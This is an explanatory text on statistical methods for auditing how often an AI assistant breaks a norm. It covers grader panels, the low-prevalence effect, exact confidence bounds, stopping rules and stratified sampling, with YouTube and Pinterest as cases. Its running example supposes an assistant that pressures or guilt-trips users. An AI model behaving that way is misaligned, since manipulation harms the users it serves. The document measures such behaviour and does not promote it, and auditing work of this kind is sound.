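If the auditor is estimating the average share of graders who flag a conversation, it is better to spread the verdicts over more conversations, because a second verdict on the same conversation adds less information than a first verdict on a new one. With votes distributed as in the earlier set of 10,000 conversations, where the average share was 0.28%, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 0.067 percentage points with five verdicts per conversation and 0.043 with one, for the same total number of verdicts. The auditor has to assign graders at random, and should still have several graders judge a subset of the conversations to measure disagreement.

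Finding the majority verdict of five graders takes at least three verdicts, but rarely all five. If the first three graders agree, the other two can't change the outcome. Nearly all conversations are harmless and get three noes, so an auditor who calls on the remaining graders only when the first three disagree can cover more than 4,900 conversations with the same 15,000 verdicts, under the same majority rule. However, the auditor can't later recalculate the rate under a rule that requires all five graders to flag a conversation, or only one.

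Whichever design the auditor chooses, the number of conversations determines the sampling error. Five verdicts on one conversation don't count as five observations. Hossain and colleagues compared good and bad responses on repeated samples of 100 items, with ten models judging each item. The difference was significant in 79% of samples when the test treated all 1,000 votes as independent, and in 52% when it counted each item once.

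### People miss what they rarely see

Human graders' error rates can depend on how common violations are, although so far we have treated them as fixed. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the same effect with letters, driving hazards, mammograms and skin lesions.

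Experts, too, are more likely to miss something when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Radiologists missed a much larger share of these cancers during screening than when six of them reviewed the same 100 cases in one session.

The most worrying figures for a norm broken once in 1,000 conversations come from a game in which players screened luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If five graders each caught 27% of violations independently, a majority vote would catch 13% of them.

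*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People could tell targets from other things about equally well whether targets were rare or common, but when targets were rare, they demanded more evidence before reporting one. The shift was large (1.8 standard deviations), and larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so publication bias may inflate the average. Few studies tested a prevalence below 1%.

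Some experiments found that rare targets caused few or no extra misses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, readily reduced the misses by letting people correct their last answer, which suggests that many came from answering too fast. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to lapses of attention. Keeping sessions short and letting graders revise their answers are easy precautions.

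All of this evidence concerns images, and deciding whether a message is pressure may be more like sorting borderline cases than finding a knife in a bag. When people sort borderline cases, the effect can reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people widened it to include milder cases. Graders who read hundreds of harmless conversations could therefore miss real pressure or start to see it in ordinary reminders. A model that judges each conversation in a fresh session isn't exposed to a run of harmless cases, so this problem shouldn't arise.

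### Mixing in known violations

An obvious remedy is to show graders violations more often. Airports do this by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and telling screeners afterwards. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on students searching for a letter T among Ls. Adding 50 known targets, with feedback, to 250 ordinary trials helped the students find a larger share of the targets in the ordinary trials, without more false alarms.

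The benefit didn't extend to unfamiliar targets. When students had to look for both T and O but the known targets were all one letter, they got no better at finding the other. Planting only invented deadlines may therefore not help graders detect guilt-tripping.

Other studies are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies tried in earlier work, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

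Even a small rise in false alarms can distort an estimated rate more than the extra detections improve it. Suppose a random sample of 3,000 conversations contains three violations, and the auditor adds 150 known violations, so that about 5% of what the graders read is a violation. If this raises one grader's sensitivity from 60% to 80%, she catches on average 0.6 more of the three violations in the original sample. If it also raises her false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.4%, she wrongly flags on average about six more harmless conversations.

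The auditor must leave the planted conversations out of the count when computing the rate. The share of planted violations that graders catch may overstate the share of natural ones they catch, because clear examples are easier to recognise than borderline cases. If the auditor plants violations only during a test, graders may also catch a larger share of violations in that test than in the rest of the audit, when violations are rare again.

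## Drawing a random sample and bounding the rate

Once the graders are ready, the auditor chooses which conversations they will read. If the auditor draws 3,000 at random from a million, probability theory can be used to bound how much the rate of violations in the other 997,000 is likely to differ from the rate in the sample. Without a random draw, the graders' verdicts describe only the conversations they read.

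Financial auditors make the same distinction. Under the US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), written for audits of federal agencies, they record whether they are taking a statistical sample, whose results they can project to the population, or a selection that represents only itself. A batch of user complaints about pushiness is a selection, so it doesn't show how common violations are, even though it may well contain more of them than a random sample of the same size.

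### Defining the population

The auditor needs a fuller definition than "a month of conversations", such as all conversations that users of the consumer app began between 1 and 30 June, in any language, excluding those from the developer's staff and automated tests. The auditor also needs a rule for when a conversation ends, because some users return to the same thread for weeks. The draw should cover the whole month, since a sample from the first week would miss the effects of an update on the 15th.

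The auditor also has to draw the same unit that the panel judges. If the auditor draws random replies and the panel judges the whole conversation containing each one, a conversation with 50 replies is 25 times as likely to be drawn as one with two. Persistent pressure takes many messages, so this method would probably overstate the share of conversations that contain it.

Whether to count cases or exposures depends on how the harm arises. Meta counts views on the assumption that harm grows with each view. For fake accounts, it estimates their share of monthly active accounts, whether or not anyone sees them. An assistant's reply usually has one reader, so the two ways of counting give similar results for the norm against pressure. They would differ if the assistant also wrote sales emails that went to thousands of people.

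A rate applies only to the places the auditor sampled. Meta's measurement covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for over 90% of views but leaves out private messages.

### Conversations that nobody can judge

Suppose users delete 20,000 of the month's conversations before the auditor draws the sample. The sample then represents only the other 980,000. Even if the auditor bounds the rate among those at 0.1%, the rate for the whole month could be as high as 2.1%, because every deleted conversation might have been a violation. That is far-fetched, but users who felt pressured may be more likely than others to delete a conversation, so the auditor can't assume the deleted ones were typical. The auditor can limit the claim to stored conversations, or draw part of the sample every day, before most deletions happen.

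Reading more of the stored conversations doesn't reveal the ones that are missing. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard for audits of US public companies, likewise says that an auditor can't find unrecorded purchases by sampling the recorded ones, and has to look in another source, such as later payments. For an assistant, the auditor could at least compare the number of stored conversations with the server's count.

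The panel may also be unable to judge some sampled conversations. Suppose it finds no violations among 3,000 but answers "cannot tell" for 15. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors testing a company's controls ordinarily count items they can't examine as deviations from the prescribed procedure. This is workable when the auditor can tolerate a deviation rate of 5%, but here, counting the 15 as violations would raise the upper bound from 0.1% to 0.77%.

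It makes sense to report both figures and to have someone look up the missing facts where possible. Drawing 15 replacement conversations would only hide the problem.

### What a sample without violations shows

Suppose the panel judges n random conversations and finds no violations. If the true rate is p, each conversation has a probability of 1 − p of being harmless, so the probability that all n are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

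(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the rate were above this bound, more than 95% of such samples would contain a violation. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, the bound is approximately 3/n. For 3,000 conversations, the exact formula gives 0.0998% and the approximation gives 0.1%. A sample of this size with no violations is therefore just about compatible with 1,000 violations in the month.

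Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which is aimed particularly at surgeons, takes the rule from "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?", a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has performed 30 operations without a certain complication can say with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 10%.

The bound is a poor forecast, because a developer who planned for 1,000 violations after a clean sample would be planning for close to the worst case. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such caution can backfire when people use the bound in further calculations. They favour a Bayesian analysis, which combines the sample with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what was known about the rate beforehand.

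When the count is zero, the upper limit depends heavily on the prior. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, a clean sample of 3,000 gives a 95% upper limit of 0.10%. With the Jeffreys prior, another common choice for someone who claims no prior knowledge, the limit is 0.06%. Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior based on real information, which in an audit might be the results of earlier months. But a sceptical reader may not accept the auditor's prior, and the 3/n bound doesn't need one.

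### When the sample contains violations

The same reasoning works for any count. If the panel finds x violations, the upper bound is the rate at which a sample of this size would have a 5% chance of containing x or fewer. A spreadsheet can calculate this as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% on each side instead, and its lower limit is the rate at which the sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing x or more. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson interval, or the exact interval.

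Many textbooks teach a simpler interval based on the normal distribution. With p̂ for the share of violations in the sample, it is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n).

The table compares the two for a sample of 3,000.

| Violations found | Estimated rate | Exact 95% interval | Normal approximation | Exact 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.123% | 0% to 0% | 0.100% |
| 1 | 0.033% | 0.001% to 0.186% | −0.032% to 0.099% | 0.158% |
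| 3 | 0.100% | 0.021% to 0.292% | −0.013% to 0.213% | 0.258% |
| 10 | 0.333% | 0.160% to 0.612% | 0.127% to 0.540% | 0.565% |

When a sample contains no violations, the normal interval shrinks to the single point zero, which implies certainty that violations never happen. With one or three violations, its lower limit is negative, which is impossible for a rate but does little harm. The more serious problem is that the upper limit can be too low. At a true rate of 0.1%, about one sample in five contains at most one violation, and the interval from such a sample lies entirely below the true rate. The nominal 95% interval therefore covers the true rate only about 80% of the time, and nearly all its misses make the assistant look better than it is.

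A larger sample doesn't reliably improve the normal interval's coverage. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) reports that when the true rate is 0.5%, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 cases but only 79.2% with 592. Coverage drops because, with the extra case, the interval from a sample with exactly one violation ends just below 0.5%, and about 15% of samples have exactly one violation.

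Brown and colleagues consider the exact interval wastefully conservative, because it often contains the true rate much more than 95% of the time. They prefer alternatives such as the Wilson interval, whose coverage is close to 95% on average but drops to about 84% at certain very low rates. They accept that an exact method is appropriate when the stated confidence has to be a guarantee, and auditors usually offer such a guarantee.

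### How many conversations a precise estimate needs

So far the auditor has only a ceiling on the rate. Estimating the rate itself takes far more reading.

When violations are rare, the number in a random sample varies with a standard deviation of about √k, where k is the expected number. The 95% margin of error, as a share of the estimate, is therefore about 1.96/√k. For a margin of 20%,

1.96 / √k = 0.2, so k = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96.

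The sample has to contain about 100 violations. At a rate of 0.1%, this takes about 100,000 random conversations, which means 500,000 verdicts if five graders judge each one. Stopping whenever the first three graders agree would still require about 300,000 verdicts. At a rate of 30%, about 220 conversations would give the same relative precision.

The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the population. A service with 100 million conversations a month and the same violation rate would also need a sample of about 100,000. A simple random sample has to be this large, but sampling suspicious conversations more heavily can reduce the number needed a lot.

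An absolute margin of error can make a small sample look more useful than it is. Mohl and colleagues planned on about 200 transcripts to estimate a flaw's rate to within 5 percentage points, if the true rate was under 10%. That margin is reasonable for flaws that common, but it is 50 times the rate in the running example.

### Graders who miss violations

If the full panel judges every sampled conversation and its majority vote defines a violation, the panel can't miss any violations in the sample. But an auditor who wants a larger sample may have a single grader read every conversation and send only the flagged ones to the panel. Finding no violations could then mean that the grader overlooked them.

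If the grader's sensitivity is s, the probability that a random conversation is a violation and the grader flags it is p × s. Putting this in place of p in the earlier equation gives an upper bound of about

3 / (n × s).

If the grader finds no violations in a sample of 3,000, the upper bound on the rate is 0.1% if she catches every violation, 0.125% if she catches 80% of them, and 0.2% if she catches half. If she catches only 27%, as the luggage-screening players did when looking for very rare items, the bound is 0.37%.

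Mohl and colleagues used this method to plan how many transcripts to check for flaws in tests of AI agents. They calculated that ruling out a flaw rate of 5% or more would take about 75 transcripts with human graders, assuming a sensitivity of 80%, and about 120 with model graders, assuming 50%. With perfect sensitivity, 59 would be enough.

These sample sizes are for 95% confidence and apply only if the graders find no flaws, the transcripts are independent draws from the same population, and people check every flag so that no false ones remain. If nobody checked the flags, the sample would have to be much larger, and the bound could never fall below the false positive rate.

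When Mohl and colleagues tested two models on four types of flaw, the estimated sensitivity was below the 50% assumed as a conservative value in five of the eight combinations. The lowest estimate was 17%, which would raise the required sample size from about 120 to about 350. Its confidence interval extended down to zero, and if a grader never notices the flaw, no sample is large enough to bound the rate.

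They also seem to have made a mistake in their figures for a stricter limit. They say that ruling out a rate of 2.5% takes 99 transcripts with a perfect grader and 199 with one that has 50% sensitivity, but the formula gives those numbers for 3%. For 2.5%, it gives 119 and 239. To rule out the running example's rate of 0.1%, a grader with 80% sensitivity would have to read about 3,750 conversations without finding a violation, and one with 50% sensitivity about 6,000.

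### Several conversations from the same user

An auditor may prefer to draw users and read several conversations from each, perhaps because a user's history helps the graders. If the assistant tends to pressure the same people repeatedly, the tenth conversation with a user adds less information than the first. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of conversations per user and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on two conversations with the same user. Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the effective sample size. This is the same formula that reduced ten correlated graders to about 3.5 independent ones.

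Suppose the auditor draws 300 users, reads ten conversations from each and finds no violations. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The 3,000 conversations provide about as much information as 1,070 independent ones, so the upper bound is roughly 0.28% instead of 0.1%.

A clean sample contains no information about ρ, so a cautious auditor can treat each user as a single observation. Finding no violations among 300 users gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of users with a violation in their ten conversations. If users have about equally many conversations, the share of conversations that are violations can't be higher than that.

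Drawing 3,000 conversations directly from the month's full list avoids the problem, even if a few users account for most of the violations, but the problem remains if the auditor wants to extend the claim to future users.

Tests of AI agents are often clustered by task, which can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Three hundred runs on each of ten tasks also make 3,000 transcripts, but with the same ρ of 0.2 they are worth only about 49 independent ones. If graders found no violations in them, the upper bound on the rate would be about 6% for tasks of that kind. More runs on the same ten tasks would hardly lower that bound.

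Mohl and colleagues suggest that assuming independence may make intervals too wide when a test's tasks are very similar, for instance because a formula generated them. This could be true if the auditor knew that either all the tasks had the flaw or none did, since reading one task would then show which. But when only some groups of tasks share a flaw and the sample covers few of the groups, assuming independence makes the interval too narrow.

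### Fixing the limit and the stopping rule in advance

Financial auditors have long had to decide whether a failure rate is low enough. In attribute sampling, they test a control by checking each sampled item for a yes-or-no property, such as the required approval on a payment. Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor sets a tolerable failure rate while planning the test. The sample size depends on that rate, the rate the auditor expects to find, and the acceptable risk of wrongly concluding that the control works.

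In the standard's example, the tolerable rate is 5% and the auditor examines 60 items. The auditor may be able to accept the control if there are no deviations, while two or more may be too many. The exact 95% upper bounds are 4.9% for no deviations, 7.7% for one and 10.1% for two. The example leaves a single deviation to the auditor's judgement, but at 95% confidence the control would also fail with one, because the upper bound is above 5%.

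The expected rate matters because a test that allows no violations often fails an assistant whose true rate is below the limit. Suppose the developer sets a tolerable rate of 0.1%, and the auditor will pass the assistant only if 3,000 conversations contain no violations. An assistant with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. If the auditor instead read about 19,500 conversations and allowed up to 12 violations, that assistant would pass about 81% of the time, while one with a true rate of 0.1% would still pass only 5% of the time.

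The auditor has to fix the stopping rule in advance because it affects the error rate. Suppose the panel finds one violation in 3,000 conversations, and the developer asks for a larger sample. If the panel reads about 1,750 more and finds nothing, the exact upper bound for one violation in 4,750 is again 0.1%, so the assistant seems to pass. But the extension gives an assistant with a true rate of 0.1% two chances to pass, and it does so 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. A second extension on the same terms raises this to 9.4%.

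GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2001) told auditors to consult a statistician before enlarging a sample or continuing to test after finding too many deviations. An auditor who expects to want a second sample can also build one into the plan. For example, the assistant could pass if the first 3,400 conversations contain no violations. If they contain exactly one, the panel would read another 1,950, and the assistant would pass if those contained none. An assistant with a true rate of 0.1% would then have just under a 5% chance of passing.

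## Sampling more heavily where violations are likely

A random sample of 2,000 conversations from the running example contains two violations on average, too few for a useful estimate. An auditor can find more by sampling more heavily where violations are likely, provided that the estimate corrects for the uneven sampling. Stratified sampling divides the conversations into groups, called strata, and samples each group at its own rate. Importance sampling gives each conversation its own probability of being drawn. In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, Liu explains how YouTube uses both methods to estimate how much of its content breaks its rules.

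### From risk scores to an estimate

For the norm against pressure, the auditor would go through five steps.

1. Give each of the month's conversations a risk score. A crude classifier will do, because the score decides only which conversations the graders read.
2. Convert each score into a draw probability, higher for riskier conversations but never zero.
3. Draw conversations at random with those probabilities, and record the probabilities.
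4. Shuffle the drawn conversations, hide their scores and have graders judge them.
5. Weight each violation by the inverse of its draw probability, and add up the weights.

If the auditor draws risky conversations 20 times as often as the others, a violation in a risky conversation counts a twentieth as much. The estimator is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ yᵢ pᵢ / qᵢ,

where the sum runs over the n conversations drawn and yᵢ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The probability that any one draw picks conversation i is qᵢ. Its population weight, pᵢ, is its share of whatever the rate counts. In the running example, every conversation has a weight of one in a million. For the share of YouTube views that break the rules, a video's weight would be its share of all views.

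The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated samples. Conversations with a high qᵢ turn up more often, but dividing by qᵢ cancels this exactly. A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every violation has some chance of selection.

### The square-root rule

The draw probabilities determine how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. Its variance is

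Var(μ̂) = (1/n) (Σ yᵢ pᵢ² / qᵢ − μ²),

where the sum now runs over the whole population and μ is the true rate. (In his version of this formula, Liu prints the population size where the sample size n belongs, so anyone copying it would get a variance that is far too small.)

An auditor who knew which conversations were violations could draw only those and get a variance of zero, but wouldn't need a sample. What the auditor may know, at least roughly, is gᵢ, the violation rate among conversations with the same score as conversation i. Putting gᵢ in place of yᵢ, the task is to make Σ gᵢ pᵢ² / qᵢ as small as possible while the draw probabilities add up to one. The standard method, Lagrange multipliers, adds a term λ Σ qᵢ and sets the derivative with respect to each qᵢ to zero:

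−gᵢ pᵢ² / qᵢ² + λ = 0, so qᵢ = pᵢ √gᵢ / √λ.

Since λ is the same for every conversation, the best draw probability is proportional to the population weight times the square root of the expected violation rate. If two conversations have the same population weight and one is 100 times as likely to be a violation, it should be 10 times as likely to be drawn.

Making the draw probability proportional to the risk itself gives exactly the same variance as a simple random sample. It finds many more violations, but the few low-risk violations that turn up have very large weights, and the two effects cancel. Substituting qᵢ = pᵢgᵢ/μ into the formula gives a variance of μ(1 − μ)/n.

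For strata, the estimator is simpler. If stratum h makes up a share Wₕ of the population and graders find xₕ violations among the nₕ conversations drawn from it, then

μ̂ = Σ Wₕ xₕ / nₕ, with variance Σ Wₕ² gₕ(1 − gₕ) / nₕ.

The best sample sizes are proportional to Wₕ √(gₕ(1 − gₕ)). This differs from the earlier rule only where violations are common. If nearly everything in a stratum is a violation, a small sample is enough to establish that.

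### Spending 2,000 verdicts

Suppose the auditor can pay for 2,000 verdicts from a single grader, one per conversation, and the grader always agrees with the panel's majority. The 10,000 conversations with the highest risk scores, 1% of the month's total, include 800 violations, a rate of 8%. The other 990,000 include 200 violations, a rate of about 0.02%.

For the high-risk stratum, Wₕ √(gₕ(1 − gₕ)) is 0.01 × √(0.08 × 0.92), or 0.0027. For the low-risk stratum, it is 0.99 × √(0.0002 × 0.9998), or 0.0140. The high-risk stratum should therefore get about 16% of the verdicts. The table compares this allocation with others.

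| How the auditor divides 2,000 verdicts | High-risk | Low-risk | Violations found on average | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 20 | about 1,980 | 2 | 0.071 points |
| Strata in proportion to their size | 20 | 1,980 | 2 | 0.068 points |
| Square-root rule | 323 | 1,677 | 26 | 0.038 points |
| In proportion to risk | 1,600 | 400 | 128 | 0.071 points |
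| High-risk only | 2,000 | 0 | 160 | 0.006 points, but around 0.08% instead of 0.1% |

All standard deviations are in percentage points, like the true rate of 0.1%. The square-root rule nearly halves the sampling error. A simple random sample would need about 7,100 conversations to match it. With this rule, the auditor would need about 27,000 conversations for a 20% margin of error, compared with about 100,000 chosen at random.

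The estimate in the last row leaves out a fifth of the violations every time, although it looks the most precise. An auditor who reported it as the rate for the whole month would be claiming that the low-risk conversations contain no pressure, without having checked any of them.

Even under the square-root rule, 84% of the remaining variance comes from the low-risk stratum. Forming the high-risk stratum from the conversations flagged by the running example's model grader would barely help. The stratum would shrink from 10,000 conversations to 2,798, but 200 violations would still be outside it, and the standard deviation would fall only from 0.038 to 0.034 points. A score that left only 50 violations outside the riskiest 1% would reduce the standard deviation to 0.022 points. When choosing a classifier for this purpose, missing few violations therefore matters more than raising few false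 alarms.

The standard deviation of 0.038 also doesn't show that the estimate will usually fall near one of two values. About 71% of the time, the 1,677 low-risk conversations contain no violation, and the estimate is around 0.08%. About 24% of the time they contain one, and the estimate is around 0.14%. The estimate is right on average, but it will seldom be very close to 0.1%.

### One mistaken flag

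The jump is so large because each sampled low-risk conversation represents about 590 others, while each high-risk one represents about 31. Wrongly flagging one low-risk conversation therefore adds 590 false violations to the estimate, or 0.059 points, which is over half the true rate. A wrong flag on a high-risk conversation adds only 0.003 points.

Liu assumes that graders are always right, and the square-root rule depends on this more than it seems to. Suppose the grader catches every violation but has the same 0.2% false positive rate as the model grader in the running example. She then wrongly flags about three of the 1,677 low-risk conversations, which contain 0.3 real violations on average. The estimate averages 0.3% instead of 0.1%.

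A simple random sample would have the same bias, because the grader would make about four wrong flags and each would add 0.05 points. But stratifying no longer helps much, since it only reduces the standard deviation from 0.122 points to 0.114. Most of the low-risk flags will be real only if the grader wrongly flags fewer than one in 5,000 harmless conversations.

Lawyers have the same problem when they search a company's files for documents relevant to a case. They sample the documents the search left out to estimate how many relevant ones it missed. Say a search returns 4,000 relevant emails and leaves out 390,000 irrelevant ones. If a reviewer reads 1,000 of those left out and wrongly marks five as relevant, the lawyers will estimate that the search missed 1,950 relevant emails. It will appear to have found only 67% of the relevant emails, even though it found all of them.

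Webber, Oard and colleagues (2010) proposed in *Assessor error in stratified evaluation* that a more authoritative reviewer check a sample of the judgments to estimate their error rates.

In the running example, the panel can easily judge every low-risk conversation that the grader flags, since there will usually be only a handful. Pinterest does something similar when its estimates change suspiciously, and sends the flags with the most influence to specialists. Checking flags removes false ones but can't recover a low-risk violation that the grader missed, which would have counted for 590.

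### YouTube's five strata

YouTube publishes a violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. In *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, Barnett (2021), a professor of statistics at MIT, reviews the method. Google commissioned and paid for the review.

A classifier gives each video a score between 0 and 1, and YouTube divides the scores into four ranges, or strata. A fifth stratum holds videos that have no score, for instance because they were uploaded shortly before sampling. Every day, YouTube samples thousands of views across the five strata, and trained people judge the videos.

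YouTube also resets the sample sizes each day, using the violation rates it found in each stratum over the previous 90 days. If uploaders learn to make bad videos that get low scores, the low-risk strata will start to show more violations and get more of the sample. Barnett suggests that 90 days may be too long when rates change quickly and recommends comparing averages over several periods.

To test whether five strata are enough, Liu worked through an invented day with 4,000 sampled views and a violation rate of 0.2%. The lowest-risk stratum had 80% of the views but got only 52% of the sample, while the riskiest 1% of views got 6%. The standard deviation of the estimated rate was 0.054 percentage points. Splitting each of the four scored strata in two lowered it only to 0.052. Liu cites textbook advice that using more than five to ten strata gains little, and adds that each stratum should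 contain enough violations to estimate its rate.

A simple random sample of 4,000 views would have a standard deviation of 0.071 points, so stratifying helps less here than in the running example. The riskiest 1% of views in Barnett's invented population has only a quarter of the violations, compared with four-fifths for the riskiest 1% in the running example. For real YouTube videos, Liu reports that the method more than tripled the number of violations in the sample and made the confidence intervals over 30% narrower.

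For the first quarter of 2021, YouTube estimated that 0.18% of views broke its rules, with a margin of error of 0.010 percentage points at 95% confidence. Barnett considers the method "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound", and he seems to be right about the sampling. His invented example of 4,000 sampled views a day would give a quarterly margin of about 0.011 points, close to the published one.

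But he did not evaluate the quality of the human reviews, and he had no access to YouTube's underlying data or code. He thinks errors are unlikely to be common, because reviewers can consult colleagues and YouTube waits 14 days after a quarter ends, which leaves time for corrections. At these rates, however, even uncommon errors matter. If reviewers wrongly marked one acceptable view in 2,000 as a violation, that would add 0.05 percentage points to the rate, five times the published margin of error.

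The review's conclusion also misstates its main result. It gives the share of views that break the rules as about one in ten thousand, or 0.01%, but the review's own table gives 0.18%, 18 times as high. Perhaps the conclusion reports the margin of error, 0.010 percentage points, instead of the rate.

### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest's system gives each item a sampling weight of

w = C^ν (s^γ + ε),

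where C is the number of times people saw the item that day, s is its risk score and ε is a small positive number. The exponent ν controls how strongly the draw favours popular items, and γ controls how strongly it favours risky ones. With γ = 0, the score has no effect. In production, Pinterest sets both exponents to 1.

The computer can draw a weighted sample from tens of millions of items without holding them all in memory. For each item, it picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates −ln(U)/w, where w is the item's weight. It keeps the items with the smallest results, as many as the day's budget allows. Items with large weights tend to get small results, so they are more likely to be kept.

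Dobi and colleagues compare this with sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels. Over a year of daily runs, using the score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. They don't report how much the intervals narrowed in production, only in a simulation with 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations, and samples of 10,000. In the simulation, moving from γ = 0 to γ = 1 raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the interval about 46% narrower.

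Raising γ to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%, but raising it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with γ = 1, and more than 1.5 times as wide as when sampling ignored the score. At γ = 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but a few items with extreme weights dominated every estimate. The number of violations in a sample is therefore a poor guide to precision on its own, as it was in the running example when sampling was proportional to risk.

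The square-root rule suggests γ = ½ only if the score is the actual probability of a violation, which it isn't in the simulation. Harmless items there score 0.2 on average and violations 0.8, so an item with four times the score is far more than four times as likely to be a violation. The best exponent therefore depends on the classifier. Dobi and colleagues advise running a pilot with γ = 0 and γ = 1 for a few days, then using the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

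A single sample can also give separate rates for parts of the service. Pinterest stores how often people in each country, or on each part of the site, saw each sampled item, so it can calculate these rates without drawing a new sample. This requires samples as large as Pinterest's, and an auditor with 26 violations in total can't subdivide them very far.

### When the risk score is wrong

A classifier's score is usually not a probability, because developers tend to train classifiers on data with far more violations than real traffic contains. Liu therefore estimates the violation rate at each score from past samples. If those samples also favoured risky cases, the auditor has to weight them too.

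Past samples can mislead an auditor in a way that later samples don't correct. In the running example, last month's 1,677 low-risk conversations most likely contained no violation. An auditor who took their violation rate to be zero and applied the square-root rule would sample no low-risk conversations this month, and so would never discover the mistake. Liu suggests redrawing the boundary between strata, or fitting a smooth curve that extends the pattern from higher scores to lower ones.

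A simpler safeguard is to set a floor on the draw probabilities. In Pinterest's formula, ε keeps every item's chance of being drawn above zero. Items without a score get a stand-in, such as the day's median, so new content stays in the draw. This keeps the estimate unbiased, but it can still be imprecise if the floor is tiny, because a violation sampled only because of the floor will have a huge weight in the estimate.

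A defensive mixture limits the weights themselves. The auditor draws a fixed share δ of the sample as if there were no risk score and the rest according to the score:

q = δp + (1 − δ)q̂,

where q̂ is the draw probability that the score suggests. No weight p/q can then exceed 1/δ. Suppose a conversation's score is so low that the auditor would draw it a hundred times less often than in a simple random sample. If it turned up among the 2,000 and the grader flagged it, it would add 5 percentage points to the estimate, 50 times the true rate. With δ = 0.2, it could add at most 0.25 points. Liu recommends a value between 0.1 and 0.5. The price is that some of the budget goes to a less efficient draw.

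Extreme weights also show up in the effective sample size that Dobi and colleagues put on their dashboards. If aᵢ is the number of cases that sampled case i represents, it is

(Σ aᵢ)² / Σ aᵢ².

For the running example's 2,000 verdicts, this measure is about 1,710 under the square-root rule and 408 when the draw is proportional to risk. The low figure is a useful warning, but the measure doesn't account for where the violations are. The square-root sample is actually as precise as a random sample of 7,100 conversations.

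The effective sample size also may not show that a score has stopped working. When Dobi and colleagues made the scores in their simulation less informative, the intervals widened by 27% and then by 63%, but the effective sample size stayed about the same or rose slightly. The estimates remained unbiased. The number of violations in the sample fell, so Pinterest monitors that as well.

None of these safeguards works if the model that assigns the risk scores also labels the sampled items. Pinterest takes its risk scores from the models that enforce its policies, but uses a separate language model to label the sample. An auditor who used one model for both could miss the same violations twice. For example, a model that doesn't recognise guilt-tripping as pressure would give conversations containing it low scores and then label the few that were sampled as harmless, an error that weighting can't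 correct.

Keeping the two apart also allows the classifier to be replaced without breaking the series of monthly rates. When Pinterest updates its scores, it runs the estimate with both the old and the new scores. The two estimates should agree apart from sampling error.

### Unfinished reviews and intervals that are too narrow

Graders may read the high-risk conversations first to deal with urgent cases. Suppose that by the deadline they have read all 323 of those but only half of the 1,677 others. If the auditor keeps the original weights and divides by the number of conversations read instead of the number drawn, the estimate averages about 0.15% instead of 0.1%. Calculating a rate for each stratum from the conversations read, and combining the rates, removes this error. This method still assumes that graders take no longer to finish violations than harmless conversations in the same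 stratum. Liu advises waiting until few verdicts are missing.

The normal interval is as unreliable for a stratified sample as for a simple one, even after graders have returned every verdict. In the running example, the low-risk conversations in the sample contain no violation 71% of the time, and the calculated standard deviation is then about 0.015 points instead of 0.038. Overall, the nominal 95% interval covers the true rate only about 77% of the time.

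Liu found the same weakness in simulations with five strata resembling YouTube's. Normal intervals performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000. Intervals based on the Jeffreys prior also missed the true rate too often in small samples, mostly by being too high. He prefers the stratified Wilson interval, which was slightly conservative.

An ordinary Wilson interval behaves as if the sample contained a few extra cases, half of them violations, so its width is never zero. With no violations among 1,677 conversations, it runs from 0% to 0.23%. Adding the same number of extra violations to every stratum would inflate the total when violations are rare, so the stratified version adjusts the number in each stratum according to the width of the overall interval.

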